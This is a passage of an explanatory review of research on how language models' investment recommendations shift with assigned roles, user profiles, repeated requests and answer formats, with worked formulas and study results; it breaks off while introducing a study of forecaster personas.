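# How consistent language models' recommendations are under role and persona prompts when the right decision is uncertain

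## When advice should change and when it should not

People increasingly use language models for advice, including on decisions where nobody can verify the best option at the time, such as how much of their savings to hold in stocks. A model's recommendation can change with the person's circumstances, as it should, but it can also change with the wording of the request and the character the model is told to play.

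Suppose a 40-year-old woman with $50,000 in savings asks two companies' chatbots what share of it she should put into a broad stock fund, keeping the rest in a savings account. Both chatbots run on the same model, but one company has set up its chatbot with the line "You are a risk manager" and the other has used "You are a growth investor". The risk manager recommends 26% in stocks and the growth investor 51%, a difference of $12,500, although nothing about her or the stock market has changed. Whether this difference is a fault depends on what the two lines describe.

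Chatbots already handle many questions about money. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number of people who ask ChatGPT about money at more than 200 million a month, though this includes budgeting and planning as well as investment. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, written for the polling firm Gallup, reports that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools for it. Three-quarters of adults had sought any guidance, so roughly 14% of all adults had used AI for it, rather than the 20% in the title of Morga's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026), a news report on the same poll.

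*AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 people commissioned by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in April 2026, found that 16% of consumers used AI for at least one personal finance task. Of those users, 61% asked it to suggest what they should do. Use is much higher among younger people interested in investing. In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40, four in five had used AI for help with investing.

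### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, give the conversion as

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

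where z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature. In their toy example a customer-service assistant has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the leading token has a probability of 64% and the runner-up 20%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the leader to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45%. The software then usually samples, which means that it draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1 the assistant would therefore pick something other than the leading token about one time in three.

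In the savings question, random sampling may matter most when the model generates the number. After the words "I would put", both "30" and "50" may be fairly probable, and the rest of the answer, including the reasons, depends on which one is sampled. Two identical requests can therefore return different stock shares, each with a fluent justification. This difference between answers to the same prompt is called repeat noise. With only one answer from the risk manager and one from the growth investor, we can't tell how much of the gap between 26% and 51% comes from the role and how much from repeat noise.

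Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the leading token, some variation remains. Providers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%) when they ran texts in batches of 32 instead of singly, and never changed when they repeated the single runs. At all 62 steps, the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. Such changes are rare, but an answer has many steps, and one changed token alters the context for the rest. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the outputs differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes without their remedy. Most of their tests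 used small models, and a different token is often just a different wording, so the effect on actual advice could be much smaller.

Some developers also cannot lower the temperature of the model they use. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.8 rejects any request with a non-default temperature, as Opus 4.7 does.

The model usually reads more than the client's message. The message follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions usually written by the company that deploys the chatbot. A line such as "You are a risk manager" normally goes there. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to set a role in the system prompt to focus the model's behaviour and tone, and adds that even one sentence makes a difference. Information about the client can also come from outside the message. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users connect their bank accounts and keeps what it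 calls financial memories, for example that someone is saving for a car, to inform later conversations. The model may therefore receive quite different information from two people who type the same sentence, and a person's advice may change because they mentioned a mortgage weeks earlier.

### Three things a persona prompt can describe

Researchers use the term "persona prompt" for different kinds of instructions. A role prompt describes the adviser, as in "You are a risk manager. Advise this client." Another kind describes an investor for the model to impersonate, as in "You are a cautious investor of 60. How much do you put into stocks?" Here the model simulates the investor's choice and has no client to advise. A user profile describes the client, as in "The client is 60 and dislikes losses." Strictly speaking, a user profile involves no persona, because a persona is a character that the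 model adopts, whether a profession, a personality or an investor, while the profile gives the model information about someone else.

Suppose the word "cautious" lowers the stock share by 25 percentage points in each case. When it describes the investor the model is impersonating, the drop may be accurate, since cautious people do hold fewer stocks. Comparing the model with real investors of that kind would test this. When it describes the client, the drop may be good advice. When it describes the adviser, the drop looks like a fault, because the client is no more cautious than before. A study that pools the three cases into one figure for "persona sensitivity" mixes faults with appropriate changes. For the same reason, a study that finds large effects from investor characters does not contradict one that finds small effects from job titles.

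It can be unclear whether a prompt describes the adviser or the user. A model could read "growth investor" in the opening example as an adviser with a certain specialism or as a person investing her own money. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) separated the two when it had twelve models read the financial reports of US companies. It placed the same outlook either in the assistant's role ("you are a short seller", someone who profits when a share price falls) or in a description of the user ("the user is a downside-focused investor"). It also asked for a neutral score of the evidence, which should stay fixed, and a personalised score, which may change. Roles changed the neutral score too. But even the study's nine roles mix the two meanings, since they include both sell-side analysis, which is a job, and retail investing, which people do with their own money.

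### Two demands on an adviser

An adviser should give the same recommendation when an irrelevant feature of the request changes, and a different one when a relevant feature changes. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) make much the same distinction in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They want stable outputs for requests that are equivalent in meaning and materially identical, and personalisation only where explicit and legitimate facts about the user justify it. The terms of a product warranty should not vary with the customer's phrasing, but medical guidance should vary with age or pregnancy. They also list personal financial planning among the areas that need consistent answers. That seems right for explaining a fund's charges, but the recommended share of stocks in a portfolio has to depend on the person asking.

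Stability and responsiveness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that tells everyone to put 60% in stocks is perfectly stable but useless as an adviser. A program that reacts to every detail will react to the relevant ones, but also to the irrelevant ones. Financial regulation requires responsiveness through suitability rules, under which advice must fit the client's goals, means and willingness to take risk. Morga points out that certified financial planners have a legal duty to give advice that fits the client, while AI tools do not.

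For the stock share, economists have a standard formula that makes the relevant features explicit:

stock share = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more stocks should earn per year, on average, than a safe asset. Variance is the square of volatility, the typical size of the yearly fluctuation. Risk aversion is a number that is higher for people with less risk tolerance, that is, less willingness to risk a loss. The formula follows from a simple account of what the client wants. Suppose she values a portfolio with a share w in stocks at

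w × excess return − ½ × risk aversion × w² × variance

The gain grows in proportion to w, while the penalty for risk grows with the square of w, so beyond some point another dollar she puts in stocks raises the penalty more than the gain. Setting the derivative to zero finds that point and gives the formula.

With an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, the variance is 0.18² = 0.0324. A client with a risk aversion of 3 should then hold 0.05 / (3 × 0.0324), or about 51%, in stocks. A client with a risk aversion of 6 should hold half that, about 26%. These are the two recommendations from the opening example. If the woman had told one chatbot that she could live with large losses and the other that she could not, the difference could be entirely justified. The size of the change matters as well as its direction. An adviser who only went from 51% to 48% when her risk aversion doubled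 would be adjusting far too little.

The adviser's job title does not appear in the formula, so a risk manager and a growth investor who serve the same client and use the same estimates of return and volatility should recommend the same share.

A role title can justify different advice when the model knows little else about the client. A pension company that writes "You are a risk manager" may have mostly cautious clients, and a user who types "act as a growth investor" may be revealing her own taste. Suppose a client's risk aversion is equally likely to be 3 or 6. The average is 4.5, for which the formula gives a stock share of 34%. If the title "risk manager" raises the probability of 6 to 80%, the average rises to 5.4 and the share falls to 29%. But once the client has stated her risk aversion, the title adds no information about it and should not change the share. A title can also change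 the task, as when a user wants a risk manager to list what could go wrong with a plan rather than recommend a stock share. A fair test of a role therefore states the client's risk tolerance and the task, and keeps both fixed while the title changes.

Small inconsistencies do little harm because, under the same assumptions about what the client wants, the loss grows with the square of the error in the share in stocks. For a client with a risk aversion of 3 and $50,000, a share 5 points off the best one is as bad as losing about $6 a year for certain. Getting 26% instead of 51% is as bad for her as losing about $160 a year. For a client with a risk aversion of 6 and the same savings, getting 51% instead of 26% is as bad as losing about $320 a year, so the same gap does twice as much harm when it gives a cautious client too much in stocks.

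### Testing advice without an answer key

The formula cannot be used to mark the model's answers right or wrong, because nobody knows the expected excess return. If yearly returns are independent and have a volatility of 18%, a century of data still leaves a standard error of 1.8 percentage points on the average. A record that averages 5% is therefore compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 1.5% to 8.5%, and over that range the formula's share in stocks for a client with a risk aversion of 3 runs from 15% to 88%. The outcome is also weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Even if 5% were exactly right and returns followed a bell curve, stocks would do worse than the safe asset in about 39% of single years and 19% of decades.

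Prabhune and colleagues argue that consistency is a useful test in advisory settings where the truth is inherently ambiguous, because an examiner can still check whether equivalent requests get equivalent answers. If the same client with the same stated risk tolerance gets a recommended share of 26% from one role and 51% from another, both shares cannot be the best for her. The examiner can tell this without knowing the best share or how the stock market will perform, but needs to agree beforehand on which features of the prompt are irrelevant and allow for variation when the same prompt is repeated.

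A consistent adviser can still be wrong. Suppose a model assumes an excess return of 10% where 5% would be reasonable. It recommends about 103% in stocks, which means borrowing to invest, to the client with a risk aversion of 3, and 51% to the client with a risk aversion of 6. It gives these answers under every job title and correctly halves the share when risk aversion doubles, but both shares are twice as large as they should be. Comparing its answers with each other would not reveal the mistake, because they all contain it. Asaad and colleagues use the score from their neutral prompt as a reference for measuring movement, and they do not claim that it is correct or that a score which moves away from it is wrong.

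## Asking the same question again, or in another format

A role effect is the average change in a model's recommendation when only its assigned role changes. It has to be distinguishable from the variation that appears when the same request is repeated, reworded or put in another format. The studies that measure this variation either give the model no role or keep its role fixed while they repeat the request.

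### Perceived risk and the decision

Two advisers can recommend different amounts of stocks because they disagree about the market's risk, or because they agree about the risk but one tolerates more of it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They had six models steer a drone through wind, assign an urgency level to an emergency patient and divide money among three assets. In each task, the model rated the situation's risk from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers sorted into one of five categories from most cautious to most aggressive.

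In the investment task, the model saw 60 steps of price changes for assets with low, medium and high volatility. The simulated market switched between calm and turbulent periods, which the model had to infer from the prices. The prompt always began with "You are an investment analyst", and the model had to give the trends, a risk score and the portfolio weights in one reply. A portfolio with more of the high-volatility asset counted as more aggressive.

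To measure repeat noise, Sun and colleagues chose one low-risk, one moderate-risk and one high-risk condition in each task and ran each 30 times per model, with no memory between runs. They report the spread of the risk score as its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a 10% spread around a mean of 50 is a standard deviation of 5 points. For the decision, they grouped answers with similar risk scores and counted how many in each group fell into its most common decision category. The table gives both figures for the investment task, and each model's rank for caution in all three tasks, where 1 is the most cautious.

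| Model | Spread of risk score, investing | Most common decision, investing | Rank: investing | Rank: triage | Rank: drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.5% | 100% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 12.0% | 97% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5% | 96% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.0% | 86% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.3% | 83% | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.9% | 70% | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly repeatable on both measures. Gemini 3 Pro was less repeatable. If its 70% held in every group, two answers with similar risk scores would fall into the same category only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on how the other 30% were spread. Grok 4's assessments of the market varied the most, but it nearly always made the same decision for a given stated level of risk. Inconsistency can therefore arise either when a model assesses the market or when it makes a decision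 based on that assessment.

The decision figures probably overstate how consistent a client would find the models. Each category covers a range of portfolios, so the weights can change without changing the category, and a group with only one answer automatically scores 100%. The model also wrote its risk score before its portfolio in the same reply, so the score became part of the input for the portfolio. This may have tied the two more closely than separate requests would have. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, an experiment mainly on GPT models, cues irrelevant to the payoffs changed the investment recommendations even though the models' probability estimates stayed close to correct.

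### Whether a cautious model is cautious everywhere

Sun and colleagues also claim that most models carry a stable attitude to risk from one task to another. For this they ran 100 more trials per task under varying conditions and fitted a curve to each model's decisions. Their measure is the area under that curve:

risk attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

where x is the model's own risk score divided by 100, and E(x) is its average decision category at that score, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). A model whose average decision falls steadily from 4 in a safe situation to 2 in a very dangerous one has a risk attitude of 3. One that goes from 3 to 1 reacts just as strongly to danger but is more cautious throughout, and has a risk attitude of 2.

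All six models ranked in the same order in triage and in investing. Across all three tasks, the authors report a Kendall's W of 1.00 (p = 0.017). Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, and 1 means they are identical. But this figure leaves out Grok 4, which was the most cautious of the six in triage and investing and the most aggressive in the drone task. Including Grok 4 lowers W to 0.62 and raises the p-value to about 0.10, calculated with the approximation that gives the authors' 0.017.

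The agreement among the other five models is still unlikely to be luck. If every order were equally likely, the chance that some five of the six models would keep the same order in all three tasks is at most 1 in 2,400. But a claim about language models in general rests on only six of them, and one completely reversed the order. Testing only Grok 4, and only on investing, would have given no sign that the order could differ for other models or tasks.

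The drone task may also be a poor measure of caution. The wind pushes the drone horizontally, but the study counts vertical moves as corrections for the wind, and a model may make those moves only to get around a wall. The role also changed, since the drone prompt called the model "a precise drone pilot". Grok 4's reversal could come from the task, the measure or the role. I put more weight on the match between triage and investing, which holds without any exclusions, though it covers only two tasks. Even so, we can learn little about the advice itself from a model's rank. The order of the models by how strongly they reacted to perceived risk changed across tasks, and an adviser has to get the strength of that reaction right as well.

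### Repeating a request for advice

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports, in percentage points, how much the recommendations vary when the same request is repeated. This was a check within a larger study of what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice for life. US adults described their finances and asked for advice in their own words. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, then converted each answer into amounts to spend and invest. Written advice is often vague ("15–25% of gross" pay, in one example), so both the answer and the conversion could add noise.

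To find out which step caused the variation, they ran the whole procedure five times for each person, and separately had GPT-5 Mini translate one fixed piece of advice five times. With the whole procedure, the standard deviation for the median person was 6.5 percentage points for the recommended share in stocks and $3,220 for recommended yearly spending. Repeating only the translation gave 1.6 points and $335. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent sources of noise add up, so the translation accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the stock share and 1% in spending, and nearly all the noise arises when the model writes new advice.

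If the noise follows a bell curve, a standard deviation of 6.5 points means that two identical requests differ by 7.3 points on average, or about $3,700 of the $50,000 in the opening example. By the earlier calculation, an error of 6.5 points does a client little harm, but half of the people in the study had noisier advice than this. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) found less noise in its set-up, where asking the same prompt twice changed the advice by 0.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the model.

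This noise matters more in an experiment on roles. With one answer per role and a standard deviation of 6.5 points, a gap of 25 points, like that between the risk manager and the growth investor, would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but a gap of 5 points would be common. Even with ten answers per role, the difference between two roles for a single client has a standard error of 2.9 points.

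Averages over many requests are far steadier than single answers. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) compares two runs of the same setup, in which GPT produced economic crisis scenarios for different countries. Across 836 pairs of scenarios, only 53% of the inflation figures matched exactly, and the largest difference was 2.6 percentage points. Yet the average deviation in inflation was 0.842 points in one run and 0.845 in the other. The model can therefore be stable on average even though a client who asks once might have received a different answer on another run.

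Lists of recommended shares also vary. Chon, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Multifaceted variability in LLM-driven stock recommendations*, asked ChatGPT and Claude for stocks, then repeated the request, rephrased it with the same intent, and changed the system prompt. All three produced statistically significant variation, but significance does not show how large the variation is. Answers vary even when the request is identical, so the effect of rephrasing is only the variation beyond that. Unlike repeating or rephrasing a request, tailoring the system prompt to the investor's preferences, as Chon, Kim and Kim recommend, ought to change the list.

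They advise keeping only the stocks that appear often across identical and rephrased requests. Suppose an investor collects ten lists and keeps any stock that is on at least six. A stock with an 80% chance of appearing on each list then makes the final list 97% of the time, and one with a 30% chance makes it 5% of the time. A stock with a 55% chance makes it only about half the time, so chance still largely determines which borderline stocks are included. A stock that appears often is also not necessarily a good investment. Chon and colleagues found that portfolios based on the models' picks struggled to beat the market consistently after adjusting for risk.

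### Changing how the options appear

A researcher can keep the options the same but change their order, their labels or what appears next to them, instead of rewording the request. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with twelve models, without assigning them a role. Each model chose between portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation, and answered with a single letter. Its choices mostly formed a consistent ranking. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in at least 95% of cases for eleven of the twelve models, and in 86% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

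The layout nevertheless had large effects. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of the probability on one letter, on average. The letter could therefore determine which of two nearly equal portfolios a model chose. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change, Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.50, the score that a threefold change in the odds would produce. Such a change turns an even split into 75% against 25%, but it moves a 95% preference only to 98% or 86%, so the favourite stays the same.

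So the layout mainly changes how strongly a model prefers an option, and it reverses the choice only when the options are close. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests models as booking agents, found something similar. It changed the format of the records, put the price first, added a mild client persona or asked for reasoning before the answer. These changes affected how decisively the models chose and how much they would pay for quality, but not the direction of their preferences. Both studies, however, always asked the models to choose between options. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* reports that GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated tasks differently in free-form and structured answers.

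### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Asking people to price two gambles instead of choosing between them can reverse how they rank them. Suppose one gamble has an 80% chance of paying $10 and another has a 25% chance of paying $32, so both are worth $8 on average. Someone who prefers the safer gamble should also want more money to sell it. Since the early 1970s, experiments have found that many people choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. According to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), research on these preference reversals contains the earliest comparisons of choices with valuations under risk.

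A 2026 experiment repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. For each pair of gambles, the experimenter asked the model which gamble it preferred, what it would sell the safer one for, and what it would sell the riskier one for, in separate requests with no memory of the others. The experiment used 28 such pairs, plus 8 control pairs in which one gamble was better outright. The experimenter worded each question three ways, used the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 25,920 calls.

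Because the answers come from separate requests, no single answer contradicts itself. The experimenter therefore calculated how often a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices would disagree:

disagreement = c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

Here c is the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and v is the probability that the model prices the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. The first term covers the classic reversal, in which the model chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher. The second term covers the opposite case, in which it chooses the riskier gamble but prices the safer one higher. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, disagreement is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

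Some of that disagreement could be noise. A model that favours the safer gamble 80% of the time in both formats has no systematic contradiction, but random pairing still gives a disagreement of 0.32. The experimenter therefore also calculated the smallest disagreement possible under any pairing, which is the difference between c and v. In the example, at most 35% of the pairs can favour the safer gamble in both formats and at most 20% can favour the riskier gamble in both, so at least 45% must disagree.

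With the main wording, the average results were as follows.

| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Chance inflates the smallest possible disagreement, because with only ten answers to each question, c and v will differ somewhat even when their true values are equal. The gap between the two directions of reversal is less affected, because it equals the average of c − v, in which chance differences tend to cancel out. At the lowest reasoning settings, the models favoured the safer gamble 29 percentage points more often when choosing than when pricing, and at the highest settings the gap was still 20 points, which is strong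 evidence of a systematic contradiction.

More reasoning helped in all four models, most in Anthropic's and least in OpenAI's. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites a similar result by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the standard axioms of rational choice but clearly fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens. But much of the improvement in the gambling experiment came from steadier answers. Total disagreement fell by 17.7 points, while the smallest disagreement possible under any pairing of the answers fell by only 7.1. At the highest reasoning settings, most of the remaining disagreement was the kind that no pairing could remove.

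The models rarely contradicted themselves on the control pairs, so they could evidently compare gambles when one was plainly better. A common explanation for the human reversals is that people focus on the chance of winning when they choose between gambles, but on the size of the prize when they set a price, because the prize and the price are both amounts of money. The models may have the same tendency, or they may have learned the pattern from published accounts of these well-known experiments. The results don't show which. Bargaining may also raise selling prices, since sellers can ask for more than something is worth to them, but this would explain the reversals only if the models added a larger margin to the riskier gamble.

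These reversals are compatible with the steady answers that Sun and colleagues found, because a model can give the same answer nearly every time in one format and, just as reliably, imply the opposite in another. Repeating a prompt measures how much answers vary within one format, so it cannot reveal a contradiction between formats. Similarly, a role that changes which of two funds a model chooses may have a different effect on the percentage it recommends or the score it gives. The gambles were much simpler than a client's finances, so the size of the reversals may not carry over to investment advice. Still, if a bank used one model both to answer customers' questions and to score the funds on its website, the model could tell a customer to buy the bond fund while the website ranks the stock fund first.

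## Changing the adviser's role while the evidence stays the same

A role can change how a model interprets the evidence, or it can change only what the model recommends. Asaad and colleagues asked for both neutral and personalised scores, which helps distinguish the two effects because a role that changes only the recommendation should leave the neutral score unchanged.

### Two scores for each filing

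The documents were 3,575 annual and quarterly reports that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, filed between 2013 and 2024. A search program picked the eight passages, each about 400 tokens long, that best matched a query, and the model saw only those. The twelve models came from the DeepSeek, gpt-oss, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. All had open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and all ran at a temperature of zero.

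Both scores ran from −1 (very negative about the company) to +1 (very positive). The system prompt instructed the model to keep the neutral score independent of the user, but allowed the personalised score and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell to depend on the user. Any change a role causes in the neutral score is spillover.

There were nine role prompts, each a few sentences long. As the short seller, the model had to play an activist who distrusts management and look for accounting problems, hidden liabilities and downside risk. As the risk manager, it had to focus on ambiguity and on rare but severe losses. As the long-only investor, who buys shares and never bets against them, it had to lean toward the company's strengths. The baseline prompt described a careful financial analyst who reasons only from the evidence shown.

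Each role was tested under two conditions. In the own-search condition, the role's wording affected both the search query and the prompt, so a short seller and a long-only investor could receive different passages. In the same-text condition, a neutral query retrieved eight passages for each filing, and every role received those same passages.

A profile condition used the same eight passages and the baseline role, but moved the outlook into a description of the user. For example, the model advised a user who wanted to preserve capital and disliked volatile shares, rather than acting as a risk manager itself. Five of the nine roles had a matching profile.

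### Splitting a role effect into parts

Asaad and colleagues estimated the role effects with a regression:

s(i, r) = a(i) + b(r) + e(i, r)

Here s(i, r) is the score that filing i receives in role r, a(i) is the filing's own level, b(r) is the effect of the role, and e(i, r) is the remainder. Every filing received a score in every role and at baseline, so b(r) is the average difference between the role's score and the baseline score for the same filing. Repeat noise largely cancels out in this average. If the difference for a single filing had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 3,575 filings would have a standard error of 0.005.

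Let A be the size of a role's effect on the neutral score in the own-search condition, B its size with the same text, and C the effect of the matching user profile. The original effect then splits into three parts:

A = (A − B) + (B − C) + C

A − B is the part of the effect that comes from reading different passages. B − C is the part that disappears when the outlook moves from the adviser to the user, and C is the part that remains after both changes. Retention, B / A, is the share of the effect that remains when the text is identical. Shrinkage, 1 − C / B, is the share of that remaining effect that disappears when the outlook moves to the user profile.

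Suppose the short-seller role lowers the neutral score by 0.40, or by 0.36 when the text is identical, and the matching user profile lowers it by 0.10. Different passages then account for 0.04 of the original effect, and moving to the user profile removes another 0.26, leaving 0.10. Retention is 90% (0.36/0.40) and shrinkage is 72% (0.26/0.36), both close to the typical results for the short seller.

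A further measure, leakage, compares the two scores in the profile condition. If D is the profile's effect on the personalised score, leakage is

L = C / (C + D)

If the profile in the example moves the personalised score by 0.40, leakage is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. Zero would mean that the profile changed only the personalised score, and 50% would mean that it moved both equally.

### How far the roles moved the neutral score

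The mean role effect on the neutral score was 0.20, with model averages ranging from 0.02 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. On average, 69% of the effect remained when the text was identical. Most of the effect therefore came from models giving different neutral scores to the same passages, and less came from their searching for different passages.

The 69% figure may understate retention because it is an average of ratios, in which a role that hardly moves the score counts as much as the short seller. Adding up the effects before dividing gives a retention of about 81%.

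The 0.20 figure, however, covers only the four roles with the strongest effects among those that had a matching profile. The mean over all nine roles, calculated from the coefficients Asaad and colleagues report, is about 0.12. The table shows the size of each role's effect, ignoring its direction and averaged over the twelve models.

| Role | What the prompt stresses | Own search | Same text |
|---|---|---|---|
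| Risk manager | severe losses, ambiguity | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Short seller | accounting problems, hidden liabilities | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Credit analyst | debt, liquidity, chance of credit trouble | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Long-only investor | strengths and sources of growth | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| ESG investor | governance, environment, labour | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Sell-side analyst | main points for a client note | 0.05 | 0.05 |
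| Value investor | balance sheet, margin of safety | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Retail investor | a careful reading by a non-expert | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Momentum trader | recent direction of results | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Two roles account for most of the movement. Even the small average for the sell-side analyst comes largely from Llama 3.1 8B. Without that model, the average would be about 0.02 with identical text.

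Larger models were not reliably steadier. In the gpt-oss family, the 120-billion-parameter model moved about twice as much as the 20-billion one (0.30 against 0.14), while in the Llama family the 8-billion model moved more than the 70-billion one (0.40 against 0.25). Gemma 4 31B moved only 0.02 on average, but this average leaves out the credit analyst role, which had no matching profile. That role raised the model's neutral score by 0.30, the largest credit effect in the study, so the low average is a poor guide for a bank that plans to deploy the model as a credit analyst.

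For a single filing, the gap between the highest and lowest scores across the nine roles averaged 0.59 with separate searches and 0.44 with identical text. Some of this gap is noise, because random variation would separate the highest and lowest scores even if the roles had no effect.

The roles shifted the level of the scores more than their order. Within a role, the fifth of companies with the highest neutral scores returned about 3 percentage points more over the following year than the fifth with the lowest, after subtracting the return of the S&P 500. The models may have learned about these years in training, so this gap is poor evidence of forecasting skill. But it suggests that spillover is less of a problem for someone who ranks companies using the same role than for someone who buys every share above a fixed score.

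### Buying and selling on the same report

The clearest case is a quarterly report that Coca-Cola filed in October 2023. The passages described $15.4 billion in cash and securities, but also a tax dispute that could cost the company $5.6 billion. Given the same text, the long-only investor gave a neutral score of +0.20 and recommended buying, while the short seller gave −0.30 and recommended selling. The baseline analyst also gave +0.20 but recommended holding, so only the short-seller role changed the neutral score.

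Asaad and colleagues picked this report because, of all 3,575, it had the largest gap between the two roles. They don't say how often changing the role turns a buy into a sell. The recommendation was also part of the personalised output, where adaptation is allowed, so the change of sign in the neutral score is better evidence of spillover than the change from buy to sell.

The report is also unusual in that more than half of the gap between the roles came from the choice of passages. The gap was 1.20 when each role searched for its own passages and 0.50 when both read identical text. The short seller's search kept only the top eight passages, and the one about the $15.4 billion ranked ninth. Across the whole sample, the short seller drew 21% of its passages from the section on risk factors, compared with 14% for the baseline analyst.

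When user profiles replaced roles, the neutral scores for Coca-Cola were steadier, staying between +0.10 and +0.20, and every recommendation was to hold. The personalised scores were supposed to differ between users, but the user who wanted growth and the user who worried about severe losses both received −0.30.

### Two ways to reduce spillover

Moving the outlook into a user profile was the stronger remedy. For the short seller, it removed 51% to 87% of the effect that remained when the text was identical, depending on the model, with a median of 73%. The profile was less dependable for roles with weaker effects. Among the 37 combinations of model and role with an effect of at least 0.05, it reduced the effect in 32 and increased it in 5.

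It is hard to tell how much of this benefit comes from placement, because the wording also changed. The short-seller role includes an instruction to probe for hidden liabilities, while the matching profile only describes the user as giving weight to debt and bad news. The baseline role used with the profiles also includes an instruction to reason only from the evidence, which the nine investor roles lack. A company that copied an aggressive role description word for word into a user profile might see less improvement.

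The other remedy was to ask for two separate scores, one neutral and one personalised, so that the model could reflect the user's preferences in the personalised one. Average leakage ranged from 5% in Llama 3.3 70B to 37% in Qwen3.6-35B, with a mean of 19% across the twelve models. Leakage measures how much the neutral score moves relative to the personalised score, though, so it can be low even when the neutral score moves, if the personalised score moves much more.

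Another experiment separated the effects of the two remedies by also running the prompts without the two-score format. With or without that format, the profile caused 16% to 39% as much spillover as the role, so the benefit of a profile doesn't depend on asking for two scores. In DeepSeek V3.1, however, the spillover that remained after both remedies was two to four times as large for companies worth less than $10 billion as for those worth more than $50 billion. The remedies may therefore protect investors less when they ask about lesser-known companies.

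The remedies also look weaker outside finance. Asaad and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on DeepSeek V3.1 with US government reports, summaries of medical trials and court opinions. The roles included a fiscal hawk, a patient advocate and a trial lawyer. The table gives the median effect of changing the role while the text stayed the same, and the median share of that effect that a user profile removed.

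| Documents | Role effect | Removed by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 0.14 | 80% |
| Medical trials | 0.114 | 11% |
| Government reports | 0.024 | 32% |
| Court opinions | 0.012 | 6% |

The paper proposes the same mechanism for all four settings and attributes the smaller role effects outside finance to documents that leave less room for interpretation. This explanation fits the court opinions, which showed almost no role effect, but not the medical result, where the effect was nearly as large as in finance and the user profile left most of it in place. A hospital should therefore not expect a user profile to reduce the role effect as much as it did for short sellers.

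The main study provides only limited evidence about the chatbots people actually use. It included none of the leading closed models. The paper describes the role as part of the system prompt, but the prompts it reproduces place the role in the user message, and the effect could be larger or smaller in the other position. The neutral score is also only a reference, so the short seller's lower score may sometimes be more accurate.

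### Whether the goal matters more than the title

The risk manager and short seller roles had the largest effects, and both direct the model toward bad news. The retail investor and sell-side analyst roles have equally recognisable titles but don't direct it toward either good or bad news, and they barely changed the score. This suggests that a role changes the answer mainly through the goal it implies rather than its title.

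*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) comes close to testing titles alone. They had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, using 2,368 descriptions of people with expertise in economics. They had filtered the descriptions for neutrality, which removed, for example, an economist optimistic about US growth. Each prompt also contained the bank's latest press release and current economic data.

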